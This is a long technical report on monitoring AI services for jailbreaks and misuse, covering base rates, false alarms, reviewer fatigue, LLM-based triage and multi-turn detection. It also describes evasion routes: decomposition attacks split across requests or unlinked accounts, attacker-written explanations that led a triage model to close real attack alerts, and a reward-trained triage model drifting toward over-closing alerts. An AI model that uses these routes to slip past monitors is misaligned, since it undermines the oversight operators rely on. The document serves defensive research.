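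An operator can also improve precision by checking only the exchanges where attacks are most likely. *Evaluating Deception* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, and OpenAI's topical classifier does something similar. If all 100 attacks on the invented service fell within the 1% of traffic that concerns one sensitive subject, the original monitor would raise only about 100 false alerts there, and its precision would be 47%. But harmless questions on a sensitive subject also resemble attacks the most. If the monitor flagged them ten times as often, its precision would be 8%.

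### What balanced tests hide

Many tests of detectors use roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests. Such a test can make a monitor that would overwhelm its operator look slightly better than one that wouldn't. Here the invented monitor is A, and B catches more attacks but flags 5% of harmless requests:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 90% | 95% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.1% | 5% |
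| Accuracy on a balanced test | 94.95% | 95% |
| F1 on a balanced test | 94.7% | 95% |
| Precision on a balanced test | 99.9% | 95% |
| True alerts a day on the invented service | 90 | 95 |
| False alerts a day on the invented service | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Precision on the invented service | 0.9% | 0.02% |

B has higher accuracy and F1 because a balanced test weights a missed attack about the same as a false alarm. Each day on the live service, B would catch five more attacks and raise 490,000 more false alarms.

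Accuracy is misleading even with a realistic mix of traffic. Monitor A would classify 99.9% of exchanges correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.999% correctly. F1 would expose the problem on a test with the live base rate, because A would score only 1.8%, but few tests use that rate. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven published evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. Where a test set contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it, and no evaluation varied that share.

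AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't be used to predict how many alerts will be false. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks in the training data would produce 12.2 false alerts for each true one, a precision of 7.6%. If 0.1% were attacks, the precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions. At the 2% attack rate, it would be 11.7% if they were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult.

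AUROC can also hide missed attacks, because it averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested MTK, the detector from Qian and colleagues' replay, on twelve families of published jailbreaks. Against one family of suffix attacks on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. Most of the attacks scored just below that threshold, so lowering it until it flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts caught all of them.

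### The rates at which researchers test detectors

Published false-positive rates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The table shows what some of them would mean on the invented service if the detector caught 90% of attacks:

| False-positive rate | Where researchers used or measured it | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Liang and colleagues' threshold, at the 90th percentile of harmless scores | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
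| 5% | Farzam and colleagues' threshold, and the looser setting of Tehabsim and colleagues | 500,000 | 0.018% |
| 1% | Google's test of perplexity filters, and the stricter setting of Tehabsim and colleagues | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | One detector in the agent tests of Abbasi and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Assuming 90% detection is generous at the lower false-positive rates, because a stricter threshold catches fewer attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal state, on four open models. They set the thresholds on real users' prompts. On Llama 2, one of the detectors, MTK, caught an average of 57% of each attack family at a 5% false-positive rate and 12.5% at 1%. The highest average at 1% for any detector and model was 41.6%, for a linear probe on Llama 3. A monitor with that performance would give the invented service about 42 true alerts and 100,000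 false ones a day. The tests used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors.

A false-positive rate measured on one collection of harmless prompts may also not hold for another. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the model it protected. They had set the threshold with only 200 Dolly prompts, but they calculated that such a small sample could explain rates only up to about 9%. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On Llama 2, this also lowered MTK's average detection rate from 96.5% to the 57% above, because much of its apparent strength with the Dolly threshold came from flagging far more traffic than intended.

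The detector in the table's last row had a false-positive rate of 0.1% on sessions like those in its training data. When Abbasi and colleagues tested versions trained without data from one subject area, the rate on harmless sessions in that area rose to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% in web browsing. Cunningham and colleagues measured deployed systems that flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic, which is lower than any rate in the table. But even at 0.036%, the invented service would have 3,600 flags a day for its 100 attacks.

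### Measuring rare errors

Very low error rates are hard to measure. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarm in a test of $n$ harmless cases. If its true false-positive rate is $F$ and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-F)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $F$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-F)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad F\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

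In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.36%, which would produce 36,000 false alerts a day on the hypothetical service.

An operator would need about 333,000 harmless cases without one false alarm to show that a monitor meets the 0.0009% false alarm rate needed for half its alerts to be real. A monitor with a rate of exactly 0.0009% would average three false alarms in a test of that size and would have only a 5% chance of raising none. The cases also have to resemble live traffic. A thousand questions with 333 paraphrases each would be much weaker evidence, since a monitor that doesn't flag one version probably won't flag the others.

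An operator can more easily put an upper bound on the false-positive rate by using live traffic and counting every flag as false. This bound is close to the flag rate, which is easy to measure precisely with millions of exchanges a day. To find the precision, though, someone has to examine the flagged exchanges. A random sample of 1,000 alerts from the invented service would contain about nine attacks, and finding nine is consistent with a precision anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.7%.

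Missed attacks are much harder to count. The monitor on the invented service misses 10 attacks a day among almost 10 million unflagged exchanges, or about one in a million. If reviewers checked 1,000 random unflagged exchanges a day, they would find a missed attack about once every 1,000 days. They would need about three million checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they found none in their first 1,000, the same 3/n bound would allow up to 30,000 missed attacks a day, so the audit couldn't distinguish this monitor from one that misses thousands of times as many.

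An operator could instead check exchanges that score just below the threshold. This might find some attacks, such as the suffix attacks that MTK narrowly missed on Llama 2. But about 2.2% of harmless prompts scored in the same range as those attacks, which would mean checking 220,000 harmless exchanges a day on the hypothetical service.

Other attacks may score far from the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, and found that they scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly benign. An audit of borderline scores would rarely find such attacks. For two production detectors, missed attacks succeeded against the target models about as often as caught ones (39–44% compared with 37–46%). These detectors missed 53–68% of all the attacks that would have succeeded.

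Operators can get a better estimate by sending known attacks through the monitor. If it catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. This test doesn't measure how many attacks of other kinds the monitor misses, which an operator needs to know to calculate the base rate. Operators also can't use the flag rate in place of the base rate. On the invented service, a monitor that flagged 0.11% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.1% would add about 1,000 flags a day, ten times the total number of attacks.

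### Thresholds that control the false-alarm rate

Since an operator can't observe most of these quantities directly, some researchers choose thresholds that come with a statistical guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that receives a safety score after each step of a response or conversation and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A low score means danger, so a higher threshold produces more alarms.

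The operator chooses a target false-alarm rate $\epsilon$ and collects $n$ safe exchanges for calibration. For each possible threshold, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of these exchanges that would trigger an alarm at any step. The operator then uses the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\epsilon$$

The count is the same as for a conformal p-value, except that it covers the whole exchange. A monitor that scores a long response many times has many chances to raise a false alarm, and the rule accounts for all of them.

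As with conformal p-values, a lower target needs more data. The 0.0009% target on the invented service requires about 111,000 safe exchanges. The guarantee again holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the false-alarm rate within the target for all but a chosen fraction of those sets. At 95% confidence, that version would need about 333,000 safe exchanges for the same target, even if none triggered an alarm.

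Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions on mathematical reasoning and on two collections of harmful exchanges. The false-alarm rates stayed within their targets, and the alarms came earlier than with a more complex method based on sequential hypothesis tests. Detection depended on the quality of the scores. The monitor caught nearly all unsafe responses in one collection when it used a classifier trained for the task. Detection levelled off below 80% when it used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier from Meta, on conversations in which testers had tried to make a model misbehave.

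The listed false-alarm targets range from 5% to 50%. A 5% target might be acceptable for catching errors in mathematics, but on the hypothetical service it would allow 500,000 false alarms a day. With enough data, the method can use a much lower target, but these experiments don't show how many attacks it would then catch.

Like the conformal guarantee, this one fails if live traffic differs from the calibration data, and MTK's results with the Dolly threshold show how far off the false alarm rate can be when that happens. An operator can use the same method to control the share of missed attacks instead, but then there is no limit on false alarms. That version also needs labelled attacks that resemble future ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to make new attacks different.

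### Snowflake's review of its own alerts

Few companies publish what they find when they check their alerts. Snowflake, a cloud data company, has described a review of 610 sessions that its detector flagged in the company's internal data. The detector looks for people who direct AI agents towards cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity, so the review covers more than jailbreaks.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
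|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

If all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be 8%. The reviewers had more evidence than a typical chatbot monitor, including the original requests, the agents' actions, their outcomes and whether anyone had authorised the work. The confirmed cases included blocked attempts and some in which the agent did more than the user asked.

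Most of the false alerts came from work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that neither the techniques an agent used nor the detector's confidence could substitute for context. A second monitor with access only to the same actions would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, since its detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. The company doesn't report how many sessions the detector screened, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Assuming the detector caught 90% of misuse, the ratio of 21 confirmed cases to 561 authorised ones would imply a false-positive rate of about 2.4% if one session in 1,000 involved misuse, or about 0.024% if one in 100,000 did. The reviewers examined only flagged sessions,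 so the amount of misuse the detector missed is also unknown.

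## Human review and alert fatigue

Snowflake's reviewers had 610 flagged sessions to judge. The hypothetical service in the previous section produces about 10,090 alerts a day, of which 90 are real attacks. If it sends every alert to a person, the size of its review team limits how many of those attacks it can act on.

### The workload

At five minutes each, 10,000 alerts take about 833 hours to read, a day's work for 104 people who each read for eight hours. In general, a service with $A$ alerts a day, $t$ minutes per alert and $h$ hours of reading per shift needs this many reviewers on duty every day:

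$$R=\frac{A\,t}{60\,h}$$

If people read for six hours of each shift and work five days in seven, the service has to employ about 194 of them.

The five minutes per alert is an assumption, and the number of readers needed is proportional to it. The service would need about ten full-time readers at 30 seconds per alert, and 417 at 20 minutes, which reviewing a long agent session could easily take.

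A reviewer who reads 96 alerts a day would see 0.86 real attacks on average, and none on about 42% of days. The team spends about nine hours reading alerts for each real attack in the queue.

### When alerts exceed capacity

Suppose the service has only 80 reviewers, who can read 7,680 alerts a day. The backlog then grows by 2,410 alerts a day. After a month it holds about 72,000, and a new alert waits more than nine days for review. By then the attacker already has the answer, and the provider can only act against the account.

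The team could clear each day's alerts by cutting review time from five minutes per alert to 3.8. Alternatively, it could close a random 24% of them unread, which would discard about 21 real attacks a day.

The operator's other option is to raise the threshold, which can help a small team see many more attacks. Ten reviewers can read 960 alerts a day. If they pick them at random from the full 10,090, they see about nine attacks. If a higher threshold reduces the alerts to 50 attacks and 900 harmless exchanges, the team can read all 950 and see all 50 attacks, even though the monitor catches far fewer than before. Reading the highest-scored alerts first has much the same effect and keeps the rest on file for automated checks.

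A mental-health service made this kind of change in 2025. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited conversations with Ash, a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. A language model read each conversation four times to check for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the flagged conversations that the app's own safety classifier had missed. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to trigger a review. This produced more false positives than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three flags.

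| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings that had to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Clinicians found no risk | 231 | 33 |
| Precision of the clinicians' queue | 16% | 51% |

The clinicians' false alerts fell by 86% and the confirmed cases by 22%. The samples come from different months, so the stricter rule may not explain the whole difference. The September data allow a more direct check, because the audit found three conversations in which a user was at risk and the chatbot offered no crisis resources, the failure it was looking for. All three had at least three flags, so the December rule would have caught them too. None of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags contained such a failure.

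The stricter rule had little downside here, but the conditions were much easier than in jailbreak monitoring. Clinicians found signs of risk in 1% of a random sample of 600 conversations, a thousand times the base rate on the hypothetical service. Most people in distress also have no reason to hide what they mean from a classifier. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI.

### Why reviewers miss attacks they have read

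Reviewers can also open an alert about a real attack and close it as harmless. Researchers have linked such errors to lack of time, distrust after many false alarms, and the rarity of real cases. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

The evidence on lack of time comes mostly from hospitals, where software warns staff about drug interactions and overdue tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish cognitive overload, which depends on the amount and complexity of work, from desensitization caused by seeing the same alert repeatedly. More staff would relieve overload but might not reduce desensitization.

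Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that time pressure and information overload contributed to their fatigue, and that they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10, and reported a greater loss of vigilance. That study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one time, so it can't show that the alerts caused these differences.

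Distrust can build up even when people have plenty of time. Laboratory experiments in the 1990s found that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it proves true, a pattern known as probability matching. A reviewer who did this on the invented service would investigate fewer than one alert in a hundred.

Evidence of distrust also comes from workplaces. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty of the studies found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated a patient's decline, and sometimes switched them off. After a fatal train collision in Washington in 2009, federal investigators found that the control system had produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week. They concluded that so many alarms would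 have desensitised the dispatchers. The hypothetical service would produce more than 8,000 alerts a day.

Some of this distrust is justified. With 111 false alerts for each real one, a reviewer should conclude that an alert is probably real only if the evidence is more than 111 times as likely under an attack as under harmless use. But reviewers may stop looking for that evidence, or apply the same standard to decisions where a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm.

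### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. On the invented service, 0.9% of alerts are real attacks, which is close to the rarer condition. If its reviewers also missed 30%, they would overlook 27 of the 90 attacks that reached them.

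The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday screening than in that session, and because the cancers were the same, harder cases can't explain the difference.

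When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study with 60 participants, attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. More time may therefore not help much. When Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly, detection did not improve.

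However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices. It suggests the task may have been too easy, since there were few errors overall. If that explanation is right, reviewers might reliably notice blatant jailbreaks even when they are rare, but miss disguised ones.

All these experiments used images. Reading a conversation is slower and depends more on judgment, so the 30% figure may not apply to alert review. But the conditions that produced it also exist there, and an operator could measure the effect by planting known attacks in the queue.

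### Security centres

The established job most like reviewing a monitor's alerts is that of an analyst in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's networks for break-ins. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people in such centres and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

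The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and other answers varied widely. One respondent said one alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200 were. Most of the alerts that analysts complained about were "benign triggers", where the tool detected what it was designed to detect but the activity was legitimate. One company sold a product whose name included "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm.

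This distinction may explain why an earlier interview study reached a different conclusion. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives could say that and still spend most of the day on harmless alerts.

Job incentives can lead analysts to dismiss too many alerts or to pass on too many. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts who monitor networks for outside customers said they passed on too many alerts because they were afraid of missing something.

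Alahmadi and colleagues also describe a 2013 case in which the retailer Target's new detection tool caught malware that was about to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. Many security centres do the same because they have seen so many false positives that they don't trust software to act alone.

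In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms and asked whether each was a real security problem, and why. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The sample is small and comes from a single centre, but the analysts had their usual tools and only six cases to judge.

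Poor explanations also matter for an AI provider. A reviewer's verdict can lead to an account suspension, which the user may appeal, or become a training label for the next classifier. A reviewer who reaches a correct verdict for the wrong reason might misjudge the next similar case.

The findings from security centres probably apply to conversation review better than those from hospitals, because security analysts and conversation reviewers both judge alerts as their main task, while alarms interrupt nurses doing other work. But an analyst can often settle a case by looking up what a machine is for or asking the customer, whereas a conversation reviewer usually can't check whether a user is really a toxicologist. Reviewers may also never learn what happened after they wrongly dismissed an alert, so they would keep learning to distrust alerts from the false alarms without learning from the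 attacks they missed.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they read more, sending them more cases can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for agents that ask a person's permission before risky actions, such as deleting files. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first $C$ cases, and after $\ell$ cases has a reliability of

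$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

Each case beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until that chance falls to 20%. A harmless action flagged for review can therefore make the reviewer more likely to approve a dangerous one later.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. A language model scored each action's risk, and the system sent actions that scored above a threshold to the reviewer.

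| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation involved no human reviewers, and Turan states that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real teams. He also chose difficult actions, and two-thirds of them were dangerous, compared with fewer than one in a hundred alerts on the invented service. The labels are open to dispute too, because three versions of a language model, prompted to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

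In this model, if reviewers' reliability stays constant, sending them more cases can only increase the number of attacks caught, and the only drawback is cost. If reliability falls as the number of cases rises, there is a best number to send. To find it, an operator would need data on how real reviewers' error rates change over a shift.

### Grouping, ranking and learning from false alarms

An operator can reduce review time without changing the monitor by grouping related alerts. If the hypothetical service's 10,000 false alerts came from 2,000 accounts and a reviewer needed ten minutes per account, review time would fall from 833 hours to 333.

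Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested grouping and ranking in a simulated company network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation contained 26 types of attack along with legitimate activity that resembled them. Canale assumed that analysts could tolerate ten false positives a day and measured how many attacks each method found within that limit.

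Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found only 1%. A method that combined weak signals about the same person or machine found 62%, with 290 false positives a day. When Canale gave less weight to rules that fired often, false positives fell to 30 a day and the method still found 62%.

A better ranking also makes attacks less rare among the alerts people read. The ten reviewers who read only the 950 highest-scored alerts would find an attack in about one of every 19, compared with one in 112 in the full queue. Besides saving time, this could reduce distrust and the tendency to overlook rare cases.

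These gains shrink as usage grows. When Canale increased the number of users and the traffic tenfold, the share of attacks that one of the better methods found within the daily limit fell from 62% to 32%. Each attack was ranked against ten times as much harmless activity for the same few places at the top of the list.

Operators can also use past false positives to suppress similar ones. In Canale's tests, one set of rules produced 4,310 false positives a day. After the system learned which rules fired on normal activity and made exceptions for them, this fell to 62, while the share of attacks detected fell from 69% to 60%. But a drop in false positives doesn't show that a monitor will detect new attacks. The tuned rules caught 85% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22% of types added later. Some of that gap may exist because nobody had written rules for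 the new types, rather than because of the exceptions.

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, built a system that ranks alerts from agent monitors by how likely they are to be false, so that reviewers can clear the likely false alarms first. In their tests, between 39% and 58% of alerts were false, and the monitors gave similar scores to true and false alerts, so no threshold separated them well. The system learns from sessions that people have verified as safe and that raised no alert. False alarms are safe sessions that the monitor flagged, so they differ from the sessions used for training, and much of the method is designed to correct for this difference.

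When reviewers had time for only 5% of the alerts, the system helped them find a third more false alarms than the best competing method. Its average precision was 0.64. A random order would score about the same as the share of false alarms, somewhere between 0.39 and 0.58, so the improvement is moderate. The task is also the reverse of the one on the invented service, where almost all alerts are false and reviewers must find the few real attacks.

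### Planting known attacks

Ranking can't entirely remove the problem of rare targets, so researchers have tried to make reviewers more alert to them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tested seven remedies and only one helped. That remedy was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right. It improved detection but also increased false alarms. Having two people search together did not help.

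Breast screening results are also discouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from 2026, describes the low-prevalence effect as difficult to mitigate.

Planting enough attacks to make them common would take a noticeable share of reviewers' time. To raise attacks from 0.9% to 10% of the queue, the invented service would have to add about ten planted cases to each reviewer's 96 alerts. Even at 10%, untrained participants in laboratory studies have missed 40% of targets or more. A much smaller number of planted cases would still show how many attacks reviewers miss and whether they miss more towards the end of a shift.

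### Triage by language models

A language model can read alerts before people do and close those it classifies as harmless. Canale tested this on two simulated days that included delayed data and changes in normal activity. The models received each alert with the events behind it and information about the people and machines involved. Of the scored alerts, 59 contained evidence of an attack. Before triage, the system had detected 39 attacks, some with more than one alert.

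| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent that could investigate | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives when they worked without limits or tools, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. The models never cited an event missing from the alert, so invented evidence did not cause these mistakes.

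Attackers could also influence the models because they had written some of the text the models read. When an attacker added a plausible innocent explanation, Flash-lite closed 22% of the attack alerts it would otherwise have kept, despite instructions not to trust such text. This could be a greater problem for jailbreaks, where the attacker writes the whole prompt.

Training can make a triage model too eager to close alerts. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending it to a person. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned 0.5 for sending it on. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is real, closing it earns more on average when

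$$(1-p)-p>0.5\,p$$

which is true whenever $p$ is below 0.4. In six training runs, the model went from closing 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types to closing between 43% and 86%. Canale suspects that the rewards caused this but could not test it directly.

On the invented service, where $p$ averages 0.9%, these rewards would favour closing any alert that lacks strong further evidence of an attack. The penalty for closing an attack would have to be about 110 points before sending a typical alert to a person scored higher on average than closing it. Security centres that judge analysts by the number of cases they close have a similar problem.

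Canale got better results by restricting in advance what the model could decide. In the recommended design, the highest-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when it reports high confidence. In three simulations, this system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and Gemini 4 discarded none of the other 25. False positives still fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, however, the model discarded four attacks. The restrictions can't help with attacks that never raise an alert, and the system detected only 14 of 81 attacks whose types Canale had excluded from tuning.

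If triage on the invented service worked as well as it did in Canale's first test, about 1,000 false alerts and between 43 and 58 real ones would remain, and eleven reviewers could read them all. If the same team opened a random tenth of the full queue instead, they would see about nine attacks. A team of 105 attentive reviewers reading the full queue would do better than triage. Triage may also be no better than raising the monitor's threshold, so an operator should compare the two on the same alerts.

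An operator can measure the triage model's misses far more easily than the monitor's, by sampling the alerts that the triage model closes. Those alerts would include 32 to 47 real attacks a day among about 9,000 false alarms. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about four or five attacks, and ten or eleven reviewers could read it in a day.

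## Evidence spread over conversations and accounts

Some misuse never raises an alert, because each request is harmless on its own and only the combination does harm. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, give the example of people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These applicants asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as ordinary applicants do.

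Splitting a task also gets past a model's own refusals. Brown and colleagues used 50 hard biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, and 45% when a weaker model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined the answers. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the steps of two harmful tasks. On average, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the steps in one prompt, 26% with the steps spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each step in a separate session. Splitting made little difference for two of the models.

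### How evidence adds up

For a single request, a monitor's true-positive rate can't exceed its false-positive rate plus the total variation distance between attacks and harmless traffic. Call that distance $\delta$, and suppose a user sends $n$ independent requests that the monitor judges together. Now replace harmless requests with attack requests one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of a flag by at most $\delta$, so

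$$\text{true-positive rate}\ \le\ a+n\delta$$

where $a$ is the false-positive rate for the whole set of $n$ requests. With a distance of 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor can catch at most 1.1% of attackers from one request and at most 50.1% from fifty. A sharper version of the bound replaces $n\delta$ with $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which lowers the second figure to 39.6%.

How close a monitor can get to the detection limit depends on how attack requests differ from harmless ones. If one attack request in 100 has a feature that never occurs in harmless traffic, flagging that feature catches 39.5% of attackers over fifty requests with no false alarms. The distance is also 0.01 if a feature occurs in 51% of attack requests and 50% of harmless ones, but counting that feature over fifty requests catches only about 0.16% of attackers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To catch half of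 them at that rate, the monitor would need about 24,000 requests from each user.

The parts of a real task usually aren't independent, because they have to fit together. Two requests may each be ordinary on their own, yet rarely come from the same person. In that case, the bound for independent requests doesn't apply, and a monitor that reads both together may do much better.

An attacker can remove most of this advantage by using many accounts. If the fifty requests come from fifty accounts that the provider can't link, the monitor again has at most a 1.1% chance of flagging each account, and it flags at most 0.55 of them on average. It still has up to a 42% chance of flagging at least one, but blocking that account stops only one request and doesn't reveal the other 49. If the service also has a million harmless accounts that send one request each, the provider would have to find that flag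 among about 1,000 false ones.

### Running scores over a conversation

The simplest memory is a score that carries over from one turn to the next. *SafeDream* (2026) uses CUSUM, a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds $\Lambda_t$, subtracts a baseline $\kappa$ and adds the result to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

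$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\Lambda_t-\kappa)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $G_t$ reaches a threshold $A$. Suppose the baseline is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%, and the threshold is 8. If every turn in a conversation has a risk of 18%, each turn adds about 1.5 and the monitor raises an alarm on the sixth, although no single turn looks very suspicious. A single turn with a risk of 50% adds 3, which isn't enough to raise an alarm on its own.

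*SafeDream* sets the baseline at the average score for harmless conversations. This risks false alarms in long conversations because the sum then has no tendency to fall. If harmless scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, a harmless conversation raises a false alarm after about 40 turns on average. Raising the baseline to −2.25 extends this to about 1,300 turns, but the attack then takes eleven turns to detect instead of six.

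A weighted average of the turns' risk scores can't exceed the highest single score, so ten moderately suspicious turns count for no more than one. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) instead adds the highest risk, the persistence of risk and the variety of risk categories. This method caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so some of this success may reflect other differences between the collections.

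Other monitors process the earlier text itself. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal memory after each turn. It had an F1 score of 0.84 on multi-turn jailbreaks, compared with 0.67 for Prompt Guard 2. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), giving a detector the user's earlier messages reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. The share of harmless conversations it flagged fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, which is still high.

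False alarms are the harder problem for several of these designs. *THRD* (2026) scores the risk of each conversation. At its lowest threshold, it missed fewer than 3% of attacks but flagged nearly all harmless queries, and doubling the threshold still left just under 20% of harmless queries flagged. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to catch 90% of attacks in its own benchmark, then tested them on about 1,000 ordinary conversations. One detector flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of these conversations, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set the threshold. Two others flagged none, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

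### Flagging a split task in time

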